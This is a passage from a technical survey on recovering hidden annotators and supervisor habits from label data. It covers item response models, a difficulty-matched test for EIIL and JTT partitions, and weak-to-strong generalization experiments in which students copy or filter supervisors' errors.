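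These results don't show that a method could recover the names of people who label items but don't write them. BERT's training data included the annotators' names, and BERT could use clues in the annotators' own writing. If labelers judge items that someone else wrote, and receive them at random, the items contain no clues about the labeler, so the only evidence is how the labels relate to the items, as with supervisors A and B.

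Geva and colleagues also tried to determine whether a model does badly on one annotator's examples because the style is unfamiliar or because the examples are hard. They moved 10%, 20% or 30% of a held-out annotator's examples into the training set, and removed other examples to keep its size the same. This should help with an unfamiliar style much more than with hard examples. Accuracy quickly rose by 10 to 20 points for the top annotators of OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, which suggests that unfamiliar style was the main problem there. It hardly changed on MultiNLI, where Geva and colleagues concluded that the differences between annotators were mostly due to difficulty.

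Giving a model the names can also reveal differences between labelers who don't write anything. When B gives half of the labels in the running example, a model without names can match at most 75% of the stored labels. With names it can match 95%, because it can follow the truth for A and length for B. If C had given all the labels and someone had attached names at random, the names would not help.

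An inferred group can't replace the labeler's name in this check, because EIIL and JTT use the label to choose the group, so the group reveals the label. A model given the error set can match every yes-or-no label by reversing the reference model's predictions on the examples in that set, even if there was only one supervisor.

### Estimating skill and difficulty together

With names and repeated labels, researchers can estimate both an annotator's skill and an item's difficulty, as GLAD does. Wullschleger, Zarharan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models*, did this with item response theory, which was developed for analyzing exams. Its simplest model is

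$$P(\text{annotator } j \text{ labels item } i \text{ correctly}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_j - \beta_i)}}$$

Here $\theta_j$ is the annotator's ability and $\beta_i$ is the item's difficulty. Wullschleger and colleagues estimated both without the correct answers, by alternating between inferring the likely true labels and updating the abilities and difficulties. They then fitted the same models using the correct answers and compared the results. On five of six datasets, the two sets of ability estimates agreed closely. The exception was CIFAR-10N, which has only three labels per image. Estimates of difficulty were less precise and less consistent.

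All six datasets have named annotators and at least three labels per item on average, and both features matter. Saravanan, Salla and Kota proved in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) that anonymous yes-or-no judgments can't separate lasting disagreement from momentary variation, but repeated judgments by the same annotator can.

Even complete records leave an ambiguity. For yes-or-no labels, the model fits the data just as well if we reverse every true label and change the sign of every ability and difficulty. Wullschleger and colleagues avoid the reversed solution by starting from the majority vote, which assumes the majority is usually right.

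Ibrahim, Nguyen and Fu (2023), in *Deep Learning from Crowdsourced Labels*, describe a similar problem when a classifier and the annotators' error rates are learned together. If $f(x)$ contains the probabilities of the true classes and $A_m$ is annotator $m$'s table of error rates, the probabilities of that annotator's labels are

$$p_m(x) = A_m f(x) = (A_m Q)\,(Q^{-1} f(x))$$

for any invertible matrix $Q$. Different tables and a different classifier can therefore explain the same labels. Ibrahim and colleagues proved that the right ones can be approximately recovered from enough labels if, among other conditions, every class has an annotator who rarely confuses it with the others and an example that clearly belongs to it.

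Dopanim, one of Wullschleger and colleagues' datasets, contains photographs of animal species that look alike. Measured against the true labels, majority vote reached an F1 of 0.81 and the simplest item response model reached 0.82. A version of that model that also estimates which species each annotator confuses reached 0.85. The improvement isn't strong evidence that the annotators had different habits, because they may all have confused the same species.

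Using the labelers' names also improved the students, but the benefit varied by dataset. On CIFAR-10N, a classifier trained on majority votes had an F1 of 0.914. The best method that used individual annotations reached 0.931, almost the same as training on correct labels (0.933). On Dopanim, the corresponding figures were 0.798, 0.825 and 0.909, so most of the gap between majority votes and correct labels remained.

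A classifier can help assess annotators even when some examples have only one label. *CROWDLAB* (2022) combines annotators' labels with a classifier's predictions on examples held out of its training, and requires only that each annotator labeled several examples. But judging annotators only by how often they disagree with a classifier would be unfair to those given harder examples.

Weerasoriya, Ororbia and Homan (2021), in *Improving Label Quality by Jointly Modeling Items and Annotators*, group items and annotators at the same time and give each pair of groups its own label probabilities. Their model can represent both hard items and unusual annotators. However, it uses a record of who labeled each item and assumes that items go to annotators at random. That assumption fails if a company sends its hardest questions to particular people, because difficulty is then linked to who did the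 labeling.

### Comparing labelers on equally hard examples

Suppose two equally skilled labelers, A and B, share 1,000 items. (They are not the A and B of the running example.) Both are wrong on 5% of easy items and 40% of hard ones, but B receives most of the hard ones:

| Items | Labels from A | A's errors | Labels from B | B's errors | Error rate of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 400 | 20 | 100 | 5 | 5% |
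| Hard | 100 | 40 | 400 | 160 | 40% |
| Total | 500 | 60 | 500 | 165 | |

If the reference model predicts the truth, JTT's error set contains all 225 errors, and 165 of them (73%) are B's, although B gave only half of the labels. B's share of the errors is higher because B labeled more of the hard items, where most of the errors are. B gave 80% of the labels on hard items and made 80% of the errors there. On easy items, both figures are 20%. Once we know how hard an item is, knowing whether it is in the error set doesn't help us identify who labeled it.

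Now suppose the items go to the labelers at random, so each labels 250 easy and 250 hard ones, but B is less accurate. A is wrong on 2% of the easy items and 22% of the hard ones, and B is wrong on 8% and 58%. The errors again fall on 25 easy items and 200 hard ones, and B again made 165 of them. Only the labelers' names distinguish this dataset from the one with equally skilled labelers. They show that B gave half of the labels at each difficulty level but made 80% of the errors on easy items and 73% of those on hard items.

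To separate the two explanations, a researcher can therefore compare the partition with the names among examples of equal difficulty. For each difficulty level $d$, let $n_d$ be the number of examples and $E_d$ the number that the method put in the inferred group. Let $n_{B,d}$ and $E_{B,d}$ be the same counts for the examples that B labeled. If the group depends only on difficulty, B's share of it at each level should match B's share of the examples. The excess is

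$$\text{excess}_B = \sum_d \left( E_{B,d} - E_d \, \frac{n_{B,d}}{n_d} \right)$$

| | Equal skill, B gets harder items | B less accurate, random assignment |
|---|---|---|
| Size of error set | 225 | 225 |
| Labels from B in error set | 165 | 165 |
| Number expected from difficulty alone | 165 | 112.5 |
| Excess | 0 | 52.5 |

The researcher can test whether an excess could be due to chance by shuffling the names within each difficulty level many times and recalculating the excess each time. For the less accurate B, the shuffled values would have a standard deviation of about 6, so an excess of 52.5 is far too large to be due to chance. The same test works for EIIL's environments or any other partition.

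The test also works in the running example, with the agreeing and clashing answers as the two levels. When B gives 40% of the labels, the error set has 200 of B's labels, compared with 104 expected from difficulty alone. If C had given every label and someone had attached the names at random, the excess would be about zero. But because the test compares labelers with each other, it can't detect a habit they all share.

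The measure of difficulty needs care because training-dynamics scores such as confidence and margin depend on the given label, as does the error set. Sorting examples into difficulty levels by such a score therefore tends to group errors together. If every difficulty level contained only errors or only correct predictions, the excess would be zero no matter how much the labelers differed.

A better measure of an item's difficulty is how often other people get it wrong, leaving out the label being tested, but even this can be too imprecise. Suppose the labelers are equally skilled, B gets harder items, and the researcher puts a random 20% of the items in the wrong difficulty level. The excess would be about 34, although the true difference is zero. Without matching it would be 52.5, so imperfect matching removes only about a third of the false signal.

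Random assignment largely avoids this problem. If each labeler receives a random selection of items, the selections will be about equally hard, so the comparison doesn't depend on measuring difficulty precisely.

### Datasets that could support the test

Wullschleger and colleagues list the main features of their six datasets, which all have named annotators and correct answers:

| Dataset | Material | Annotators | Items | Labels per item | Average annotator accuracy |
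|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10N | Small photographs | 747 | 50,000 | 3 | 82% |
| CIFAR-10H | Small photographs | 2,571 | 10,000 | 51 | 95% |
| Dopanim | Animals that look alike | 20 | 10,484 | 5 | 66% |
| SentimentPolarity | Film reviews | 203 | 4,999 | 5.6 | 77% |
| MusicGenres | Music clips | 44 | 700 | 4.2 | 73% |
| RTE | Sentence pairs | 164 | 560 | 10 | 84% |

LabelMe, a collection of photographs of scenes, also has a version that identifies the worker behind each label.

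To run the test, a researcher would keep one randomly chosen label per item, hide the labelers' names and apply EIIL or JTT. The researcher could then use the remaining labels to measure difficulty.

CIFAR-10N already comes in a similar form. *Outlier Gradient Analysis* (2024) describes three versions of its labels. One uses a single annotator's label for each image, and 17% of these labels are wrong. Another uses the majority vote, which is wrong 9% of the time. The "worst" version uses a wrong label wherever an annotator gave one, and 40% of its labels are wrong. This version would be unsuitable for the test because favoring wrong labels exaggerates every annotator's error rate.

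A reference model could probably predict the truth fairly well on CIFAR-10N. *Human and AI Perceptual Differences in Image Classification Errors* (2023) trained models on the dataset's human labels with 13 methods designed to resist noise. All the models were more accurate than the human labels, which were 82 to 83% accurate. So if JTT used a reference model like these, its error set should contain many human errors.

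*Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (2021), which introduced CIFAR-10N, also found patterns in those errors. People favored some classes over similar ones, and their errors were more complex than the usual simulated ones. Such patterns could come from the habits of particular annotators or from images that anyone would find confusing, so they would make a realistic test for methods that infer hidden labelers.

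It is hard to get enough labels from each person. If the test keeps one label per image, the average CIFAR-10N annotator would have about 67 labels, of which 12 would be wrong. In CIFAR-10H, the other 50 labels on each image would give a good measure of its difficulty, but the average annotator would have only four labels in the test. Dopanim would have about 520 labels and 180 errors per annotator, but only four other labels for judging each photograph's difficulty.

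When individual annotators have given too few labels, researchers could look for groups of annotators instead. *Toward Annotator Group Bias in Crowdsourcing* (2021) found that annotators from the same demographic group tended to have similar biases.

A researcher could also design the comparison so that each annotator's items are equally hard. Two Dopanim annotators would have about 550 photographs in common if the photographs were assigned at random. Randomly keeping one annotator's label for each shared photograph would give both annotators similar sets. AMER, a dataset of video clips labeled for emotion, has fewer items but much more overlap between its main annotators. *SimLabel* (Zhang, Lian and colleagues, 2025) reports that three of AMER's 13 annotators labeled nearly all 5,207 clips. Randomly keeping one of their three labels for each clip would leave about 1,700 labels from each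 annotator. But people can reasonably disagree about emotions, so AMER would be better for testing supervisor match than for testing whether the student learns the truth.

The shared photographs would also allow a check for false matches. The researcher could choose two annotators of similar skill and keep one's labels mainly on the hard photographs and the other's mainly on the easier ones. The researcher could then repeat the test, choosing at random whose label to keep for each photograph. If the inferred groups matched the annotators' names only in the first test, the method would be separating labels by difficulty rather than by annotator.

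For chatbots, the best candidate is probably MultiPref. *Whose Gold?* (2026) reports that two crowdworkers and two experts judged each of the dataset's 10,461 comparisons. A researcher could keep one randomly chosen judgment per comparison and test whether an inferred partition separates crowdworkers from experts. *Whose Gold?* also considered PRISM, another preference dataset, but PRISM assigns one participant to each conversation. No two people judge the same item, so the labels alone can't show whether a participant judges differently from others or had a harder conversation.

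## Experiments in which weak models supervise strong ones

When the supervisor is a model, a researcher can have it label every example, then check each label against the truth. Weak-to-strong experiments can therefore show which of the supervisor's errors a student copies. This matters for JTT and EIIL, which divide the data by which labels a model fails to predict and so can miss errors the model has copied.

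### Which errors students copy

Burns and colleagues set the pattern for these experiments in 2023. Their weak supervisors were small language models trained on correct labels, and their main measure was the *performance gap recovered*:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student's accuracy} - \text{supervisor's accuracy}}{\text{accuracy of the same student trained on correct labels} - \text{supervisor's accuracy}}$$

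If the supervisor is right 60% of the time, the student 70%, and a student trained on correct labels 80%, the performance gap recovered (PGR) is 50%. GPT-4 typically had a PGR of about 50% on language tasks when trained on labels from a model comparable to GPT-2.

The students still copied some errors, since they agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right. But larger students agreed less with the supervisor's errors than smaller ones did, even though they had more capacity to learn them. Burns and colleagues suspected that this depended on how easy the errors were to imitate, and tested the idea with artificial labels:

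| Source of the wrong labels | Result |
|---|---|
| A simple model that uses some of the student's own features | Student hardly better than the labels |
| Random flips, with the same share of wrong labels | Student much better than the labels |
| The simple model, with random flips added | Student about as good as the simple model without the flips |
| A weak model whose answer appears in every prompt | PGR of about 0.002, compared with about 0.2 without the added answers |

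In the third row, the student filtered out the random flips but kept the simple model's mistakes. The random flips correspond to A's slips in the running example, and the simple model's mistakes correspond to B's habit.

Burns and colleagues also made several sets of labels that were equally accurate but wrong on different examples, and the students' accuracy varied widely depending on which set they were trained on. When the wrong labels were on the longest examples, students learned the errors much faster than a weak model's ordinary mistakes. A grader who misjudges long answers would leave a similar pattern.

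The finding about larger students may not carry over to human supervisors. Burns and colleagues point out that their students had never been trained to imitate small models, whereas future models will probably be very good at predicting what people think and say. A student that predicts people well could easily copy their errors.

### Copied errors stay out of the error set

Suppose a supervisor labels 1,000 answers and gets 200 wrong. It accepts all 100 of the long incorrect answers, and its other 100 errors are scattered among the remaining answers. A student that learns the habit of accepting long answers but not the scattered errors is right 90% of the time, compared with the supervisor's 80%. The student's only errors are the 100 long incorrect answers it accepts.

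Every label in that set is wrong, so a developer who checked a few would probably think the method had worked. Deleting the set would raise the share of correct labels from 80% to 89%. But the retrained student would still accept every long incorrect answer, because the labels that cause this error would still be in the data.

Error splitting therefore misses the errors that do the most damage. When B gives half of the labels in the running example, JTT can still help because the error set contains A's true labels on clashing answers. But the supervisor in the new example never gives a true label on a long incorrect answer, so JTT has no useful examples to upweight.

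Stopping the reference model early may not help either, because pretrained students can learn the task before they learn the supervisor's errors. Burns and colleagues found that when the student was much stronger than its supervisor, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell during its first pass through the data. An early error set would then contain many of the supervisor's errors, and upweighting it would train the next student to repeat them.

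One of their own methods treats disagreement in the opposite way, by adding a term to the loss that rewards confident predictions even if they contradict the label. The student can then keep its own answer instead of learning the supervisor's mistake. On language tasks, this raised the typical PGR for GPT-4 from about 50% to nearly 80%. The method works when the student's confident answers are usually right. When the supervisor's answer appeared in every prompt, the average PGR was only 4.6%.

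### What the amount of disagreement shows

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved a relation between disagreement and improvement. They call the student's remaining disagreement with its training labels the *misfit*. With average squared differences as the measure of error,

$$\text{student's error} \;\le\; \text{supervisor's error} - \text{misfit}$$

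The student therefore improves on its supervisor by at least the misfit. To prove this, consider the set of functions the student could learn. Training finds the one closest to the supervisor's labels. If the true function is also in the set, and any average of two functions in the set is too, then the lines from the student to the supervisor and to the true function form an angle of at least 90 degrees. By a version of Pythagoras's theorem, the squared distance from the supervisor to the true function is at least the sum of the squared distances from the student to each of them.

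The same arithmetic applies to the previous example, where the supervisor's 20% error minus the 10% misfit equals the student's 10% error. The developer can measure only the misfit, which would also be 10% if the supervisor were wrong 10% of the time and the student never, or if the supervisor were wrong 40% of the time and the student 30%.

With pooled labels, the misfit describes only the blend of all the supervisors.

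The theorem also assumes that the student can represent the truth, but real students sometimes reject correct labels. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, studied 12 pairs of language models on 15 tasks. They compared each student with a copy trained on correct labels. The student was right on 72% of the test questions that the supervisor got wrong and the copy got right, but on only 42% of those that the supervisor got right and the copy got wrong. Disagreement can therefore mean that the question is hard for the student, even if the supervisor knows the answer.

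Goel and colleagues also measured how similar the models' mistakes were. Their score compares the observed agreement between two models, $c_{\text{obs}}$, with the agreement expected from independent models of the same accuracy, $c_{\text{exp}}$:

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

On yes-or-no questions, two independent models that are each right 80% of the time would agree on 68% of answers. If they actually agree on 84%, their similarity score is 0.5. Students gained less from supervisors whose mistakes were more like their own. The correlation between similarity and gain was −0.85, or −0.35 after adjusting for the difference in accuracy between supervisor and student.

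Among 130 language models, the more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. This is a problem for error splitting on labels from several strong models, because if the student starts with the same wrong belief as its supervisors, their shared error will not appear as a difference between supervisors or as a disagreement with the student.

### Weak supervision with a shortcut

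*Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (Liu, Dong and Lei, 2025) studies a supervisor trained on data containing a shortcut. A minority of the examples, such as waterbirds on land, conflict with the shortcut. The supervisor trains on correctly labeled data in which the minority share is $\eta_\ell$. It then labels new data in which the minority share is $\eta_u$, and the student trains on those labels.

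Their theorem gives each model's error on test data with a minority share of $\eta_t$. It covers a simplified model in which both the supervisor and the student fit a linear function to their features. If the two represent the groups in unrelated ways and the student has plenty of labels, the errors are proportional to

$$\text{supervisor: } \; p + (\eta_t - \eta_\ell)^2 M, \qquad \text{student: } \; 1 + (\eta_u - \eta_\ell)^2 M$$

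Here $M$ measures how far apart the groups are in the supervisor's features, and $p$ is one more than the number of features the supervisor uses to represent them. When $\eta_u = \eta_\ell$, the student's error is 1, so the student always does better than the supervisor. When the shares differ, the student can do worse, no matter how many labels it gets.

For example, suppose the minority makes up 40% of the supervisor's training data, 10% of the student's and 50% of the test. With $p = 2$ and $M = 20$, the supervisor's error is 2.2 and the student's is 2.8. In this model, the student ignores the groups and learns the supervisor's average behavior over the student's training examples. The student does worse because the supervisor's errors average out best on the mixture the supervisor was trained on, and the student's mixture is different.

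Liu, Dong and Lei found the same pattern in image classification, using five pretrained vision models as supervisors and students on Waterbirds and three similar datasets. When the supervisor had learned from imbalanced data, the student gained more from new images with the same imbalance than from balanced ones, although balancing the data usually helps keep a model from relying on a shortcut.

To improve the student when the shares differ, the method trains it on the supervisor's labels, selects the examples on which it is most confident, and retrains it on those alone. Retraining uses the same loss as the first network in Learning from Failure, but here the loss is meant to limit the influence of wrong labels that the student confidently contradicts. The method needs no group labels.

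The table gives the average relative improvement over ordinary weak-to-strong training:

| Dataset | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 7.0% | 21.1% |
| BFFHQ (age, with gender as the shortcut) | 4.3% | 3.8% |
| BG-COCO (cats and dogs, indoors and outdoors) | 7.5% | 7.7% |
| ImageNet-9 (objects on varied backgrounds) | 11.7% | Not defined |

Average accuracy improved in 67 of the 70 combinations of models, dataset and imbalance. Selecting confident examples mattered most when the supervisor had been trained on imbalanced data and the student's data was balanced. In that setting, retraining on all the Waterbirds images instead of only the confident ones lowered worst-group accuracy by 8.6 points. Liu, Dong and Lei found that selecting confident examples tended to leave out minority images, which brought the student's mix of images closer to the supervisor's.

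The method therefore removes many of the examples that JTT would upweight. Upweighting them makes sense when their labels are correct, as in the original Waterbirds data, but a biased supervisor is most likely to mislabel the minority images.

Keeping only confident examples would not correct for supervisor B's habit. When B gives 40% of the labels and the network doesn't memorize them, the half of the data it is most confident about consists entirely of answers on which length and correctness imply the same label. Retraining a student on that half would give it no basis for following correctness rather than length.

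### Choosing among known supervisors

Other experiments use several weak supervisors. *Co-Supervised Learning* (Liu and Alahi, 2024) uses image classifiers trained to specialize in different subjects. When there are eight supervisors, each covers 125 of the 1,000 classes in ImageNet. For any image, the method can get a label from every supervisor and has a record of which supervisor gave each label, but not of which one is right.

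It uses the student to choose. The student first learns from a generalist supervisor. Its current prediction $\hat y$ then stands in for the correct label, and the method assigns the image to the supervisor

$$\hat k = \arg\max_k \; P(k \mid x)\, p_k(\hat y \mid x)$$

The first factor is how likely supervisor $k$ is to be the right specialist for the image, and it can be the same for all supervisors. The second is the probability that supervisor $k$ assigns to the student's answer. The student then trains on the chosen supervisors' labels, and the process repeats with more specialized supervisors. The method also discards labels that differ too much from the student's predictions.

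Liu and Alahi compared these choices with those of an oracle that knew the correct answers. When the oracle chose, each doubling of the number of specialists raised the accuracy of the chosen labels by more than five points. The student's choices achieved about two thirds of that improvement. With eight specialists, the full method beat training with a single generalist by more than 15% in PGR. On DomainNet, which contains images in six styles such as sketches and photographs, its advantage was 14% or 17%, depending on whether the supervisors gave probabilities or single answers.

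The formula resembles the expectation step of a mixture model, but Liu and Alahi don't have to estimate how each supervisor behaves. They can look up each supervisor's answer, so the only unknown is the correct answer.

Using the student's prediction in place of the truth also has a drawback. Suppose A and B both label every answer and the student has learned to follow length. B always agrees with the student, so the method chooses B whenever A and B disagree, even when A is right.

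*Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar danger. Its method, RAVEN, trains the student on a weighted average of the supervisors' predictions and adjusts the weights during training. The student can therefore reduce its loss by giving most of the weight to whichever supervisor already resembles it. To guard against this, RAVEN starts with equal weights and uses only examples on which all the supervisors agree.

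Jeon and colleagues tested RAVEN on photographs from unfamiliar cameras, hospitals and years. Without using correct labels, RAVEN usually gave the most weight to the most accurate supervisor. Its average accuracy on three datasets was 53.2%, compared with 49.5% for a version of co-supervised learning and 45.6% for a single weak model. Using one weight per supervisor also worked better than using separate weights for every example, although separate weights are more flexible. They attribute this to the difficulty of optimizing so many weights.

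But these supervisors had all learned from correct labels, and in the main experiments they differed only in their random starting points. A supervisor with a consistent habit could mislead RAVEN. If A and B both label all 1,000 answers, we would expect them to agree on 500. All 500 shared labels follow B's length rule, but only 450 are correct, because on the other 50 A's mistake happens to match B's. If the student can detect length, the starting phase trains it to follow length. It can then bring its loss to zero by giving B all the weight, because length predicts all of B's labels.

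### A supervisor's value depends on the student

The same supervisor can harm one student but not another, depending on what each can detect. Suppose B gives half of the labels and a student can detect correctness but not length. B's labels look random to that student, so it learns the truth from A's. A student that can also detect length instead follows B's length-based rule and is wrong on half of the answers.

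Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, worked out this effect for students that make predictions by a linear method and measure error by squared differences. In the simplest case, the student keeps whatever part of the labels its features can represent and loses the rest. Let $w$ be the weights given to the supervisors, $e_w$ the error of their weighted average, and $P e_w$ the part of that error the student can represent. The student's error is

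$$R(w) = A + \lVert P e_w \rVert^2$$

where $A$ is the error the student would have even with correct labels. Errors outside the student's features disappear, and errors inside them pass through in full. *What Makes a Strong Model?*, a 2026 analysis of linear regression, also finds that the student inherits its supervisor's error one for one in the directions it learns and suppresses it elsewhere.

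A supervisor's accuracy does not reliably predict how accurate its student will be. Li and Cai describe two cases in which the supervisors have the same average error of 5, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other. The cases differ only in whether the student can represent the supervisor's largest errors.

Unlimited unlabeled data would not reveal the value either. Li and Cai demonstrate this with two possible worlds that have the same inputs and supervisors but different truths. Each input has three independent features, $u$, $z$ and $v$, which are equally likely to be 1 or −1. The student can use $u$ and $z$ but not $v$. In both worlds, the supervisors give the labels

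$$g_1 = 2u + z + v, \qquad g_2 = -2u + z - v$$

In the first world, the correct label is $\tfrac{1}{2}u + v$. In the second, it is $-\tfrac{1}{2}u - v$.

| | First world | Second world |
|---|---|---|
| Error of supervisor 1 | 3.25 | 11.25 |
| Error of a student trained on supervisor 1 | 4.25 | 8.25 |
| Error of supervisor 2 | 11.25 | 3.25 |
| Error of a student trained on supervisor 2 | 8.25 | 4.25 |
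| Best weights for supervisors 1 and 2 | 5/8 and 3/8 | 3/8 and 5/8 |

Training a student on supervisor 1 makes predictions worse in the first world and better in the second. Since a developer without correct labels would see the same data in both, any rule for deciding whether training helps must be wrong at least half the time in one of them. The best weights also differ between the two worlds. Equal weights are the safest choice, with an error of 2.25 in either world, compared with 2 for the best weights.

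Comparing the supervisors with one another can't reveal an error they all share, and Li and Cai show that such an error can change which weights are best.

### The cost in clean labels

A few correct labels can provide the missing information. Li and Cai proved that the expected extra error from choosing imperfect weights is at most

$$\frac{v^2 d}{n}$$

where $n$ is the number of clean labels and $v^2$ bounds the average squared size of the labels. The number $d$ counts the independent ways in which students trained on the different supervisors can differ, and it is at most one less than the number of supervisors. With nine supervisors, 160 clean labels are enough to keep the expected extra error below 5% of $v^2$. The size of the student doesn't enter the formula. If the developer knows exactly how the supervisors were trained, $d$ can be smaller.

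Deciding whether training on each supervisor's labels helps is a separate problem that requires its own clean labels. In simulations, Li and Cai counted how many were needed to get all these decisions right 90% of the time. When the decisions depended on unrelated information, the number rose from 175 for 2 supervisors to 749 for 256. When they all depended on the same information, about 100 to 110 labels were always enough.

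If a supervisor's habit affects only 1% of inputs, a random sample of 100 clean labels has a 37% chance of including none of those inputs. A developer who suspects a particular habit would do better to collect clean labels on inputs where it would show, such as long incorrect answers.

These results cover linear students, and all the experiments use synthetic data. In one constructed set of supervisors, the rank correlation between accuracy and value to the student was 0.34 when their errors followed a pattern and 0.70 when they did not. Li and Cai leave open how often accuracy is misleading in practice.

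In these experiments, the developer also knows which supervisor gave each label and has every supervisor's label for every unlabeled input. Missing identities cannot make the task easier, because a developer who has them could ignore them. Without them, the developer can weight only individual examples or inferred groups, not supervisors, and a group may contain labels from several supervisors.

### Mixed weak labels without a record

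Recent work on weak supervision mostly tries to find reliable labels, whoever gave them. *Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, 2026) gives each label from a weak supervisor a trust score and trains the student only on labels with high scores. These students matched, and sometimes surpassed, students trained on correct labels. The selection tended to favor easy examples, so the score depends on the difficulty of the example as well as the quality of the supervisor. *DC-W2S* (2026) judges labels for biological reasoning by whether several weak supervisors agree and whether similar examples have similar labels. This method needs a separate label from each supervisor, which a pool with one label per example does not have.

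Some current experiments use pools of labels without a record of who gave each one. *Decision Shifts, Lost Label Functionality, and an Inconclusive Grounding Audit* (2026) trained students on 4,330 examples, most of them about whether a claim was supported. People had carefully labeled 353 of these. The other 3,977 (92%) had "weak or silver" labels, and the archive had no complete account of how each one was produced or checked. The study used the mixture as it was and warned that differences between the sources could have affected all of its results.

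No published weak-to-strong experiment appears to have tested whether EIIL, JTT or a similar method can recover hidden supervisors. The test proposed earlier for datasets with named annotators would be easier to run with models. A researcher could train one supervisor on correct labels and another on labels with a planted habit, then have both label every example. Repeating the test with habits that are easier or harder to imitate would show how much supervisor match depends on what the reference model copies.
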